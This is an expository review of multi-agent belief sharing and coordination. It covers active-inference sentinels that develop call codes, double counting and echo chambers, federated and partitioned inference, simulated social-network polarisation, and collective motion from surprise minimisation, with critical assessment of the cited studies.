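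Partners can also coordinate by doing different things. Miao, Dale and Galati (2023), in *(Mis)align*, give the example of two people searching a room for a lost item, who can both look at the bed or split up, with one checking the bed and the other the table. They review studies in which alignment helped joint performance and others in which too much alignment harmed it. In their own simulations, whether two agents acted alike or took complementary roles depended strongly on the task. They represented the task by settings for how much each agent drives or inhibits itself and the other. Because they chose these settings by hand, the simulations illustrate how a task could shape coordination but don't explain how people recognise which kind of coordination a task needs.

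### Improvising duos

*Music Between Two Minds* (Daikoku, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) examines a human counterpart of the songbirds' duet. Six duos of professional musicians took turns improvising solos on the jazz standard *Autumn Leaves*. The researchers used a statistical model trained on 456 other jazz solos to calculate the surprise of each note, −log₂ P, where P is the probability that the model gave the note in its context. A note with a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3 bits. Surprise in this sense measures how unusual a note is for jazz, which may differ from how much the note surprised the partner.

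The musicians kept their own melodic styles. In 90% of takes, the two partners differed significantly in how predictable their pitches were, and a classifier could often tell from a single solo who was playing. Their rhythms were much more alike, differing significantly in only 39% of takes, and changed together from one take to the next. Some of the melodic difference may be due to the partners in each duo playing different instruments.

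Daikoku and colleagues also examined hand-offs between the two players. They measured how far each solo's average surprise departed from that player's own norm, after removing any steady trend over the take. Across 415 hand-offs, players tended to follow a partner's more surprising solo with a less surprising one. The correlation was −0.19 for rhythm and −0.10 for pitch. The researchers suggest that the players jointly keep the music from becoming too unpredictable, each taking fewer risks when the other takes more.

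These relationships are weak, accounting for about 4% and 1% of the variation, and the method could produce some of the effect by itself. Removing a straight-line trend from a short sequence makes neighbouring values slightly negatively correlated. The takes had ten solos on average, and at that length even random solos would show a correlation of about −0.1. The researchers compared the duos with shuffled versions of the same solos, but they shuffled them after removing the trend, which eliminates this side effect from the shuffled versions, so the comparison can't rule it out. The pitch result may therefore reflect no interaction. The rhythm result is about twice as large and has the same direction in all six duos, so it is better evidence that partners compensate for each other, at least on this one tune.

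### Agreeing on terms

The human evidence supports limited convergence. Partners need enough in common to interpret each other and notice misunderstandings, and how much they need to share depends on the task. Maze players need to count boxes the same way. Two observers of a display need to mean the same thing by "fairly sure", but they benefit from making different errors, since a partner who made all the same errors would add nothing.

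The maze players and the observers also wanted the same result as their partners, so these experiments don't test whether a shared model would make people cooperate when their interests differ. Pickering and Garrod give two reasons to doubt that it would. People can argue about whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain only if they agree on who the parties are and roughly what they stand for. And a maze player could lie about their position in the same style of description their partner was already using.

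## How do agents pool what they believe?

The pairs of observers that Bahrami and colleagues tested seemed to share only how sure they were, and so to give the weaker observer too much weight. Artificial agents can share more. In the sentinel paper, Friston and colleagues have each agent broadcast a whole probability distribution over states of the world, so listeners learn both what it believes and how confident it is. They use the term federated inference for agents that observe a world from different positions and exchange beliefs to estimate its state together.

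### Adding up log probabilities

Three messages determine a single agent's belief about a hidden state, such as where the stranger is. One is what the latest observation implies, and the other two are what the agent's beliefs about the past and the future imply about the present. All three are log probabilities, so adding them has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. A function called softmax (σ) then rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. When agents share beliefs, agent n adds the messages of every other agent m to its own:

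sₙ = σ[observationₙ + pastₙ + futureₙ + Σₘ (observationₘ + pastₘ + futureₘ)]

The part in round brackets is agent m's log posterior, which contains everything agent m believes about the stranger's position. In ordinary Bayesian updating, agent n would take from agent m only the evidence provided by m's observation.

For example, two sentinels watch the same bush, and one starts out more doubtful that it hides a fox. Each has its own sensor, which is right 80% of the time, and both report a fox.

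| Probability of a fox | First sentinel | Second sentinel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the readings | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After its own reading | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Belief updating: it also learns the other's reading | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| Belief sharing: it adds the other's log posterior | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With belief updating, the sentinels have the same evidence but still disagree because they started from different priors. With belief sharing, they agree because the second sentinel's doubts count for both. Friston and colleagues liken this consensus to a "hive mind", in which agents inherit each other's priors as well as each other's evidence. This helps if the second sentinel has watched the bush for years and has good reason to doubt. But if both sentinels got their prior from the same source, they would count it twice, which the next section discusses.

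### From messages to calls

In the equation, agents read each other's beliefs directly. Separate agents cannot do this because their Markov blankets allow each agent to affect another only through what the other observes, so the sentinels communicate their beliefs through calls.

In the first simulations, call 3 stands for location 3, but any other one-to-one code would work equally well if all the agents used it. A call contains more than a word does, because it resembles a chord in which the loudness of each note gives the probability of one location. With such a code, the message a listener hears equals the sum of the other agents' log posteriors, so the listener's belief changes exactly as in the equation above. The boundary keeps the agents formally separate, but it doesn't make them more critical of what they hear. A listener could discount the calls by assigning its hearing a lower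 precision, but the researchers used this setting only to switch communication off.

Confident agents automatically have more influence. An agent that considers all nine locations equally likely leaves the listener's belief unchanged, because it supports each location equally. An agent that gives one location a probability of 0.9, and divides the rest evenly among the other eight, multiplies the odds of that location against any other by 72. Friston and colleagues describe the first agent as quiet and the second as speaking loudly and clearly. A confident agent has this influence even when it is wrong. Agents do not hear their own calls, so they can't mistake them for new evidence.

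### Keeping watch together

In the simulations, the stranger occupies one of nine positions around the three sentinels, at one of two distances, and either stands still or circles them. A sentinel can tell friend from foe only when the stranger is close, and it cannot see movement, so it infers direction from successive positions. The sentinels share their beliefs about the stranger's position, distance and friendliness, with a separate channel for each kind of belief.

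The agents call out at the same moment as they observe, so each caller uses its previous observation to predict where the stranger is now. The call helps only if the caller has inferred the stranger's movement correctly.

Friston and colleagues show a run of eight time steps in which the stranger starts in front of the first sentinel and moves clockwise. The first sentinel announces where it expects the stranger to be, and the others look that way as far as they can. The third sentinel doesn't see the stranger until step five, but it is sure of the position by step three. In a repeat of the run without communication, it became sure only at step five. Communication lowered the sentinels' free energy at almost every step. The exception was the first sentinel at step three, when less well-informed calls from the other two seem to have distracted it. This single run illustrates how the mechanism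 works but doesn't measure how much communication helps on average.

### Learning and inventing a language

These sentinels knew from the start what each call meant. To find out whether an agent could learn this, the researchers gave one sentinel a child that saw and heard the same things as its parent but did not know which call went with which state. The child learned by counting how often it heard each call while believing that the stranger was in a certain position. Old counts gradually faded, so roughly the last 32 experiences dominated.

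After 32 episodes of 16 steps each, the child's code was almost the same as its parent's. The child then took its parent's place, and the next sentinel had a child. By the time children had replaced all three parents, the code had hardly changed, although the calls for distance and friendliness had become slightly less precise. In some episodes the stranger never came close, so no agent could learn anything about friendliness.

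In another simulation, three sentinels had no existing language to learn. They started with random associations between states and calls and went through 512 episodes. They learned by counting, as the child had, but they also simplified their models, weakening associations when a sparser model explained their experience better. They expected from the start that calls would be precise. This expectation was partly self-fulfilling, because an agent that commits to a precise code also produces precise calls for others to learn from.

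The three sentinels' codes were nearly identical after about 128 episodes. By the end, almost every position had its own call, but positions 5 and 6 shared one. Telling nine equally likely positions apart takes 3.17 bits of information, or 2.95 bits if two of them share a call. This fits the roughly three bits that Friston and colleagues report.

Some researchers check directly that agents' codes match. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), a study of agents that communicate between separate environments, notes that most work on emergent communication does not investigate whether agents that coordinate successfully also interpret their signals the same way.

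Still, the sentinels invented a shared vocabulary rather than a full language. They could already see, they divided the world into the same nine positions, and they had a separate channel for each kind of belief. They also had no reason to mislead one another. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their account falls short of linguistics proper.

Calls can also teach an agent to interpret what it sees. In the last simulation, all three sentinels understood the calls, but one did not know which sights went with which states. Its inferences were as good as the others' after about 64 episodes when it could hear them, but without their calls it learned slowly and was still unskilled after 512. The calls served as labels for what it saw, as when a parent points to a picture and names the object. The other two sentinels had accurate models. If those models had been wrong, the novice would presumably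 have learned their mistakes just as readily.

### Other ways of pooling

The term "federated inference" recalls federated learning, a way to train neural networks on data that stay on people's phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each phone trains a copy of the network on its own data, and the system averages the resulting updates into one shared model. The method needed a tenth to a hundredth as many rounds of communication as a standard method that synchronises after every step. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, let devices exchange updates with their neighbours and prove that training converges even for the irregular objectives typical of neural networks.

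Friston and colleagues argue that their agents communicate more effectively than devices in federated learning because the agents exchange full distributions, whereas the devices typically exchange gradients, which are noisy estimates of how to adjust the network. But the tasks are very different. A sentinel's belief about the stranger's position consists of nine numbers, while a full distribution over the weights of a large network would be far too big to send.

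They also suggest that agents could protect their privacy by developing a code that only those with the same "belief space" can read. This protection could be weak. In their own simulation, the child learned the code within 32 episodes by watching the same scenes as its parent, and an eavesdropper might do the same.

Partitioned variational inference is closer to what the sentinels do, because it divides the task of minimising variational free energy among several parties. Ashman, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Partitioned Variational Inference*, give the example of hospitals that want to build a diagnostic model together without sharing patient data. The hospitals agree on a model and on a prior p(θ) over its parameters θ. Each hospital m then summarises what its own data imply in an approximate likelihood tₘ(θ), and the joint belief is proportional to the product:

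q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × t₁(θ) × t₂(θ) × …

In each round, a hospital receives the joint belief and replaces its own old summary in it with its actual data. It then fits a new approximate belief and sends back only the change in its summary. The prior therefore enters the product once, however many hospitals take part. If the process settles, it has found a local optimum of the optimization that one computer with all the data would have performed. It may instead oscillate or diverge, although Ashman and colleagues found that smaller steps prevented this in practice.

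The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a much simpler rule in 1974. Each person in a network repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions, and the weights never change (Wolitzky 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*). The group reaches a consensus if everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and opinions do not get caught in a cycle.

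Averaging makes poor use of evidence, however. Suppose one sentinel gives the true position a probability of 0.9, while the other two have seen nothing and give it one in nine. The average is only 0.37, whereas adding log probabilities gives 0.9. Averaging also cannot produce more confidence than the most confident member has, even when several members have independent evidence for the same conclusion. This caution may be useful when members' evidence overlaps. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) shows that averaging can still lead large societies to the truth, and that it does so if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero as the society grows.

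Computer scientists also use the word "consensus" for protocols that get a group of machines to settle on one value, such as the next entry in a shared record, even if some of them crash. The machines only need to agree, so the value doesn't have to be true of anything.

| Method | What the parties exchange | What they must already have in common | What the method guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
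| Belief sharing | Posterior beliefs about the current state | The same set of states and, for calls, the same code | Agreement, if each adds all the others' log posteriors |
| Federated learning | Weights or gradients | The same network and training objective | Convergence of training, under certain conditions |
| Partitioned variational inference | Changes in approximate likelihoods | The same model and prior | A local optimum for all the data, if the process settles |
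| DeGroot averaging | Opinions | The same question | Consensus, in a suitably connected network |
| Consensus protocols | Proposed values and votes | The same protocol | Working machines never settle on different values |

### Everyone looks in the same place

Agents that pool their beliefs perfectly can still duplicate each other's work. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, point out that robots with the same belief about an area also agree on which part would be most informative to visit. Each robot counts everything the group would learn there as a gain from its own plan, so they all go to the same place, and no method of combining their beliefs afterward can undo the duplication.

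Wu and colleagues keep robots from choosing the same destination by having them commit to plans one at a time. Each robot announces how much evidence it expects to collect and where, and the next robot plans as if the group already had that evidence. They tested this on three simulated robots that mapped a varying quantity across a square. When the robots combined their beliefs correctly but planned separately, they chose the same destination about 14 times per trial. When they announced their plans, they never chose the same destination, and the average error of their map fell from 0.330 to 0.129.

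A much cruder rule, in which each robot explored only the part of the square nearest to it, worked equally well, with an error of 0.131. It did better than the announcements on real temperature data from a laboratory, which the robots' model fit poorly (an error of 0.292 against 0.354). If a shared model is wrong, agents may explore better by spreading out than by going where the model predicts they will learn most.

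This problem is less severe for the sentinels because they sit back to back and each can turn only within a limited range. In effect, the researchers have already divided the horizon among them.

### When the agents' models differ

The main assumption in all the sentinel simulations is that the agents have the same model of the world and the same frame of reference. They number the nine positions from a common starting point. If each numbered them from its own front, a call of "position 1" would make the others look in the wrong direction. Friston and colleagues suggest that each agent could instead use its own frame and learn its own mapping between calls and positions, but they did not simulate this. The channel also has to preserve the message, and they note that water would distort calls suited to land.

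Some differences between agents, such as having different sensors, are fairly easy to handle. In Wu and colleagues' method, a robot can use a message without knowing what sensors the sender has, because the message describes the environment rather than the sensor readings. But the robots must have the same set of unknowns.

Dagan, Cinquini and Ahmed (2024), in *Scalable Factor Graph-Based Heterogeneous Bayesian DDF for Dynamic Systems*, relax this requirement. Suppose one robot tracks targets 1 and 2 and another tracks targets 2 and 3. They exchange beliefs only about target 2 and remove any information they already shared. The first robot then adjusts its estimate of target 1 using its own model of how the two targets are related. This is valid only if targets 1 and 3 are independent once target 2 is known. That condition tends to fail as the robots discard old time steps to save memory,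 because discarding them creates new dependencies among the remaining variables. Dagan and colleagues therefore use an approximation that restores the independence and keeps the robots from becoming overconfident. Their method worked in simulations and with real robots, including when half of the messages were lost. Both robots must still know that they mean the same object by "target 2".

*Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) notes that most models of emergent communication assume agents share a common perceptual space. It finds that agents without one can adapt their signals and still communicate, although the mismatch affects how efficient and consistent the signals are.

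Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, measured what agents lose when their perception differs. Two agents looked at slightly different versions of the same photograph, each through its own fixed vision network, and developed captions from scratch. The speaker proposed a caption made of arbitrary symbols, and the listener compared it with a caption of its own. If the proposal fitted the listener's view at least as well, the listener always accepted it. Otherwise, the listener accepted it with a probability equal to the proposal's likelihood divided by that of its own caption. The listener then learned from the caption it had kept, and the agents swapped roles. They had no common reward and never saw each other's internal states.

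After training on about 118,000 photographs, pairs of agents with identical vision networks developed the best shared captions. Pairs with moderately different networks shared fewer distinct captions, but each was about as specific as those from identical pairs. Pairs with very different networks shared fewer and vaguer captions, which reflected one agent's way of seeing more than the other's. So agents with different models can develop common symbols, but the symbols may not serve both equally well.

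Ochiai and colleagues also tried other rules for accepting captions, including accepting every proposal or a random selection. Captions produced under the original rule conveyed more visual information and did not degenerate. Under that rule, the listener checks a message against its own evidence before learning from it, whereas a sentinel adds whatever it hears to what it already believes.

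## When does sharing beliefs create false confidence?

Suppose two agents both think there is an 80% chance that a bush hides a fox, because the same neighbour told them so yesterday. Neither has seen anything since. If they share beliefs as the sentinels do, each adds the other's log posterior to its own, which multiplies their odds together.

| | Odds of a fox | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
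| Before they talk | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| After one exchange | 16:1 | 0.94 |
| After two exchanges | 256:1 | 0.996 |

A third exchange would take the odds to 65,536:1, and still nobody has looked in the bush.

Researchers call this error double counting. The agents treat information they already had in common as if it were independent evidence from each. The two sentinels in the previous section also arrived at 0.94, but their result was correct because each had its own sensor reading of a fox. An agent that hears "0.8" cannot tell from the number alone whether it reflects new evidence or information the agent already has.

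Repeated conversation is enough to cause double counting, even without a common prior. If both agents start at even odds and one gets a single reading that favours a fox by 4:1, the first exchange correctly brings both to 4:1. In the second exchange, each sends the other that same reading as if it were new evidence, and the odds rise to 16:1.

Confidence grows without limit only if the agents believe the world doesn't change. If they thought the fox had a 10% chance of arriving or leaving between exchanges, they would discount their old beliefs a little each time, and the probability would level off at about 0.98. Without new evidence, however, it should fall towards 0.5.

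### Two ways to remove the copies

One repair is to divide out the common belief. If n agents start from the same belief q₀ and update it separately to q₁, q₂ and so on, the product of their posteriors contains q₀ n times, so n − 1 copies have to go:

q ∝ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) / q₀ⁿ⁻¹

For the two agents above, this gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, so their odds stay at 4:1 however long they talk. *Federated Posterior Sharing for Multi-Agent Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Wang, Wu and Imani, 2025) applies this correction to problems with a finite set of hypotheses.

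The other fix is for the agents to keep their common belief and send only what new observations add to it. If the first agent gets a new reading with a likelihood ratio of 4:1 and the second sees nothing, they send factors of 4 and 1. Both then multiply the common odds of 4:1 by these factors and get 16:1. Multiplying their full posteriors would have given 64:1.

Wu and colleagues prove that both repairs give the belief that a single computer with all the data would reach, provided that the agents' observations are independent once the state of the world is known. Sending only new evidence is more robust when messages get lost. An agent that adds up whatever has arrived still has a valid belief, based on less data, whereas dividing by an outdated common belief can produce impossible results such as negative counts. Agents that hear from each other indirectly also have to record which evidence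 they have already added. Otherwise, an agent's reading can pass through two others and return to it, and the agent will count it again as new evidence.

A more cautious method is to average the agents' log beliefs with weights that sum to one, as *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) does. Two agents who both hold odds of 4:1 then stay at 4:1, without having to work out which evidence they share. But like DeGroot's averaging, this rule is too cautious when the evidence is independent. Two agents with separate readings worth 4:1 each also stay at 4:1, when they should reach 16:1.

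### Echo chambers and self-doubt

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) studied double counting in agents that move between connected locations on a graph to find a stationary, rewarding object. Each agent has a detector that is right 80% of the time about whether the object is at the agent's current location. The agent also receives its partners' full beliefs about the object's location and takes them at face value, as in the sentinel paper.

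In one simulation, two agents started with a slight suspicion that the object was at location 11 or 13, as might happen during a long search. The researchers restricted the agents' movements so that they could not gather evidence about this, but the agents still became more confident with each step. Çatal and colleagues call this an echo chamber, and say that agents usually remain stuck in one unless they all change their minds enough at the same time.

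In another simulation, four agents started with a strong but false belief that the object was at location 1. They could move freely, and all of them eventually visited location 1 and observed that the object was absent. Even so, they could not rule out that location. The researchers call this self-doubt, because the agents discount their own observations in favour of what the group believes.

Looking did not help because the partners' messages far outweighed an empty reading, as a rough calculation shows. An empty reading from this detector divides the odds of location 1 against any other location by four. If three partners each consider location 1 nine times as likely as some alternative, their messages multiply those odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

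To prevent this false confidence, Çatal and colleagues propose likelihood sharing, in which an agent sends only what its latest observation implies, not its earlier beliefs. Its partners can then use it as an extra "pair of eyes". When the researchers repeated both simulations with this rule, the suspicion about locations 11 and 13 no longer grew, and the four agents stopped ignoring the evidence that location 1 was empty.

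The researchers also compared the methods over all combinations of starting positions and object locations, with five repeats of each. Pairs that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as pairs that shared full beliefs. Both did better than agents that did not communicate and agents that moved at random. This comparison shows no improvement over sharing full beliefs, although the researchers claim improved performance in the paper's introduction.

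One likely reason is that the agents typically started without favoring any location, so they had no misleading prior to count twice. Also, counting everything twice makes an agent overconfident without changing which location it considers most likely, and a searcher mainly needs to know where to look next. The four agents did badly because they counted an old belief many times and each new observation only a few times.

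### When overconfidence is expensive

Wu and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots help show when double counting matters. In RockSample, a standard test problem, rovers cross a grid of rocks, half valuable and half worthless. They gain 10 points for sampling a valuable rock and lose 10 for sampling a worthless one. They can examine rocks from a distance, but their sensors are less reliable from further away.

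Three rovers pooled their beliefs every five steps. Multiplying their posteriors gave beliefs that differed substantially from those of a computer with all the data, while counting their common belief only once matched the computer's beliefs to within rounding error. But the average reward over 1,000 trials was 31.4 points with both methods.

The rovers in these trials correctly assumed that half the rocks were valuable. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero, so counting this prior three times has no effect. The rovers overcounted only their earlier readings, which were right more than half the time.

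The researchers then gave the rovers a prior with log odds of −1.5, so they expected only 18% of rocks to be valuable. Counting the prior three times at each exchange lowers that 18% to about 1% after the first exchange and about one in 700,000 after the second, unless the rovers' readings outweigh it. Removing the extra copies raised the reward from 26.5 to 30.9 and the accuracy of the rovers' beliefs from 0.72 to 0.95. The corrected rovers still started with the wrong prior, but they counted it only once, so a few good readings could overturn it.

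Double counting caused serious harm for the three map-making robots of the previous section, even though their prior was correct. Each exchange at least tripled the precision of their shared map, whatever the data. The robots soon expected to learn nothing more, so they stopped exploring. Active inference agents are particularly vulnerable to this because they choose actions partly for the information they expect to gain, and a falsely certain agent expects to gain none by checking its beliefs.

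The table shows the average error of the final map, with and without the announcement of plans.

| | Simulated field, separate plans | Simulated field, coordinated plans | Real temperatures, separate plans | Real temperatures, coordinated plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common belief counted three times | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| Common belief counted once | 0.330 | 0.129 | 0.589 | 0.354 |

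Robots need both corrections. If their map is overconfident, they explore too little even when they go to different places. If they plan separately, they duplicate each other's work even with an accurate map.

This duplication is also a kind of double counting, but of information the robots have not yet collected. A sensor that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about a yes-or-no question whose answer is unknown. If another robot has already taken such a reading, a second reading adds only 0.21 bits. Robots that plan separately each expect to contribute the full 0.53 bits.

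In the RockSample trials, correcting how the rovers combined their beliefs did not remove this overlap. They still examined the same rock in the same round about 10 times per trial. Coordinating their plans reduced this to about 6 and added 2.8 points to the reward. Most of the reduction came from rovers announcing which rocks they intended to take, and only a little from the evidence they expected to gather.

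Exact fusion guarantees only that the robots reach the belief their model implies, and that model was wrong for the real temperatures. Simply dividing up the square still worked best on the real field. A deliberately underconfident rule, which gave new evidence a third of its proper weight, did about as well in these mapping tasks as exact fusion with coordinated plans. Its errors were 0.343 on the real field and 0.134 on the simulated ones. Both methods did far better than counting the common belief three times.

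### What likelihood sharing leaves out

A likelihood message is only as good as the sender's understanding of what it has seen, and agents may influence one another's understanding. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) analyses groups whose members pool both their beliefs and their interpretations of the hypotheses, meaning the observations they think each hypothesis predicts. These agents pool whole models of the evidence, while Çatal and colleagues' agents exchange single likelihood messages.

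In one example, people follow hospital admissions to judge whether a vaccine works. Some expect an effective vaccine to keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital, while others expect only a clear reduction. As they talk, their expectations converge on a standard that depends mainly on the most influential members. Everyone then quickly becomes certain of whichever hypothesis best fits the data by that standard. If the standard is unrealistically demanding, the group can unanimously reject a vaccine that gives good but imperfect protection.

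Sharing interpretations can also correct a group whose members misread their data, if someone who reads it accurately has enough influence. But if everyone already interprets the true hypothesis correctly, sharing can't improve what the group learns, and can make it worse when members observe different kinds of data. These results depend on the strong simplification that agents revise their interpretations only through conversation, never by comparing them with the data. Still, the model shows that a group can become confidently wrong without counting any observation twice.

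Likelihood sharing also discards useful knowledge, such as the well-founded doubts of a sentinel that has watched the same bush for years. A newcomer that receives only new readings has to build up that knowledge itself.

Hallgren and colleagues demonstrate the value of sharing conclusions in a simulation based on eighteenth-century theories of combustion. According to the phlogiston theory, burning materials release a substance and should lose mass, while according to the oxygen theory, they take up oxygen and gain mass. In the simulation, burning took up gas and increased mass. Eight agents observed only the gas, for which the two theories made the same average prediction, and eight others observed only the change in mass.

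When the agents shared only what they would expect to observe under each theory, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. The gas observers needed to know which theory the mass observers, who had better evidence, supported. The mass observers happened to be right in this simulation, but if they had been wrong, they could have misled the gas observers in the same way.

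### Choosing whom to read

In the simulations in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), agents choose whom to listen to, unlike the agents discussed so far. Between 12 and 30 agents form a network loosely modelled on Twitter, and they assume that exactly one of two ideas is true. At each step, every agent posts one of two hashtags, depending on which idea it believes, and reads the latest post of one neighbour. It then uses that post to update its beliefs about which idea is true and what that neighbour thinks.

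Agents choose whom to read by how much they expect to learn. They have no preference for agreement or for being right, but Albarracin and colleagues gave them a biased assumption, that posts are more informative when their author believes the true idea. An agent that leans towards the first idea therefore expects to learn most from neighbours who lean the same way, and reads them out of curiosity. The researchers call this epistemic confirmation bias.

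To see how this affects a single agent, the researchers gave it two neighbours who always posted opposite hashtags. When its bias was strong, it became nearly certain of one idea, most likely the one favoured by the neighbour it happened to read first. If it also believed that its neighbours rarely changed their minds, it soon read mainly the one it agreed with. When it had little bias and thought its neighbours often changed their minds, it kept reading both and stayed undecided.

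The researchers then ran networks of 15 agents for 100 steps, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. They measured polarisation as the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that any two agents gave the first idea at the end. Three things promoted it:

- **Sparse connections.** With few links, networks often polarised whatever the agents' bias, because groups that never read each other settled on an idea independently.
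- **Confirmation bias.** Strong bias led to polarisation in most runs even when each pair of agents had an 80% chance of being linked.
- **Habit.** Agents that became more likely to read a neighbour each time they did so polarised more, especially if they also had a strong bias.

Dense connections were the best protection against polarisation. The researchers also expected agents to polarise less if they thought their neighbours changed their minds often, because they would keep checking what everyone believed. According to the paper's discussion, this happened, but its results section reports the opposite at lower levels of bias and no clear effect at higher ones. The simulations therefore give no good reason to rely on this effect.

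Dense connections protect the agents from polarisation but not from false confidence. Neither idea is true in this model, and the agents observe only each other's posts, so any certainty they reach is unfounded. In a set of example runs, agents started with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. Some networks reached consensus and others split into two confident camps, but the consensus was no better supported than the split.

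The measure of polarisation is also crude. One dissenter among 15 agents produces nearly the same score as an even split, and Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not show whether agents who agree are linked to each other. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a group is an echo chamber only if its members agree, listen mainly to one another and do not grow further apart over time.

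In one simulation, agents exchange opinions, such as being for or against a new tram line, and the beliefs behind them, such as that trams reduce traffic. Requiring agents to keep their opinions and beliefs consistent produced more echo chambers of belief, but smaller ones. These results come from a corrected version of an earlier paper, in which a mistake in the code for the third condition made all the echo-chamber figures wrong. The new figures still support five of the six original hypotheses.

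### From simulated agents to people

Albarracin and colleagues wanted to explain why, in earlier studies, information on Twitter and Facebook mostly reached users with similar leanings, and people debating vaccination online in Italy formed separate camps. Their simulations show that trusting like-minded sources slightly too much could be enough to produce such camps, even if people sincerely wanted to learn and nobody lied to them.

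The simulation does not show that human echo chambers form for this reason. The researchers built the bias into their agents and did not fit the model to human data. They set the reliability of a hashtag at 73% because it was an intuitive middle value. The links between agents were random and never changed, whereas people follow and unfollow each other, and platforms select what people see. The paper's introduction describes people conforming because their group offers them food, shelter and protection from exclusion, but the simulated agents gain nothing by belonging to a group.

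*The nature of beliefs and believing*, a commentary by Albarracin and Pitliya (2022), cites the paper to support the claim that misinformation spreads extremely fast in echo chambers and leads to radicalisation. The paper's simulations can't support this claim, because neither of the two ideas in them is false and the agents only read and post.

Different mechanisms can also produce similar echo chambers. Çatal and colleagues' agents reinforced each other's beliefs because they counted the same information repeatedly, while Albarracin and colleagues' agents did so partly because they chose whom to read. We can't tell which mechanism is responsible just by seeing that a human group is confident and closed, and the two may need different remedies. More connections reduced polarisation in the simulated social network, but the four agents that could not give up location 1 were already hearing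 from one another at every step.

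## What can a group do when each member only minimises its own surprise?

The agents in the previous sections send each other beliefs, or calls and posts that represent them. Fish in a school turn together and keep the school's shape without sending such messages. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) simulates such groups with agents that each try only to keep their own prediction errors low. These agents exchange no messages and have no model of what their neighbours believe.

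### Why a simulated fish keeps its distance

Older models treat animals as particles that exert "social forces" on each other. Each particle moves away from neighbours that are too close and towards those that are far away, and in many models it also turns to match their heading. The modeller writes these rules by hand.

Heins and colleagues instead give each agent a model of its average distance to the neighbours it can see. The agent believes that this distance always drifts back towards a certain value, η. It observes both the distance and how fast the distance is changing, and it adjusts its heading v accordingly:

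dv/dt = π × (observed rate of change − predicted rate of change) × (average direction of the neighbours)

Here π is the precision that the agent assigns to its observations of the rate of change.

Suppose η is 1 and the agent expects the distance to its neighbours to approach η at a rate of half the remaining gap per second. If they are 3 units away, it predicts that the distance will shrink by 1 unit per second. If the distance stays the same, the error is +1, and the agent turns towards them. If they are only 0.5 units away, it predicts that the distance will grow by 0.25 units per second. If the distance again stays the same, the error is −0.25 and the agent turns away, so the same expectation produces both attraction and repulsion.

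When the distance stays at η, the agent has no error to correct and swims straight. It needs no rule for matching its neighbours' heading, which fits experiments on two species of fish. Heins and colleagues also show that such a rule emerges if agents have expectations about the angle between their own heading and their neighbours'.

According to the paper's abstract, collective motion emerges here "without explicitly building behavioral rules or goals into individual agents". That is fair about rules, but η is in effect a prior preference, so it works like a goal. The school stays together because the researchers gave its members a preference for being near others.

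### How individual beliefs shape the group

Like real animals, some groups of 50 agents swam in one direction, some milled around a common centre and others swarmed without order. The pattern depended partly on how precise the agents assumed their senses to be. As they assigned more precision to changes in distance, groups became more likely to mill than to travel. At still higher precision, they tended to travel again but were also likely to break up. Groups were also likely to break up when precision was very low.

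In another simulation, the researchers told some agents in a group of 30 about a target 10 units away. These informed agents expected their distance to the target to shrink to zero. A group succeeded if it came within 0.25 units of the target in 15 seconds without breaking up. Groups with more informed members succeeded more often, but only if members gave each other a moderate amount of weight. When they gave each other too much, they attended to one another and missed the information in the informed agents' movements, and when they gave too little, the informed agents reached the target without the rest.

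The uninformed agents' model doesn't include the target, so they never form a belief about it. They reach the target by keeping a steady distance from neighbours that are moving towards it. A group can therefore use what a few members know even though the others never learn it.

The researchers also let agents revise, as they swam, their assumption about how smoothly sensory noise varies over time. They then gave between 1 and 25 of the 50 agents false prediction errors that imitated an approaching object. Groups whose members could revise the assumption turned more sharply, and their response depended more on how many members had been disturbed. This sensitivity would help a school escape from a predator that only one fish has seen, but in the simulation, which had no predator, it amplified a false alarm.

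These results are a proof of concept, and Heins and colleagues did not fit the model to data from animals. They also excluded runs in which the group broke up, so the measured patterns apply only to groups that stayed together.

Ants coordinate differently, by changing their surroundings. *Active Inferants*, a 2021 model by Friedman and colleagues, simulates ants that find food in a T-shaped maze and form scent trails. A trail lets later ants find the food without meeting the ants that discovered it.

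### Understanding a partner without sharing its goal

The simulated fish have compatible expectations from the start. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) study agents whose goals can differ. They independently vary whether an agent understands its partner and whether the two pursue the same goal.

Two agents live on a ring of 60 cells. Each has two targets, one shared with its partner and one of its own, and prefers them equally. Neither agent knows its own position, so each has to infer it from a chemical signal. The strong agent detects the signal with a probability of up to 0.99, and the weak agent with a probability of up to 0.05.

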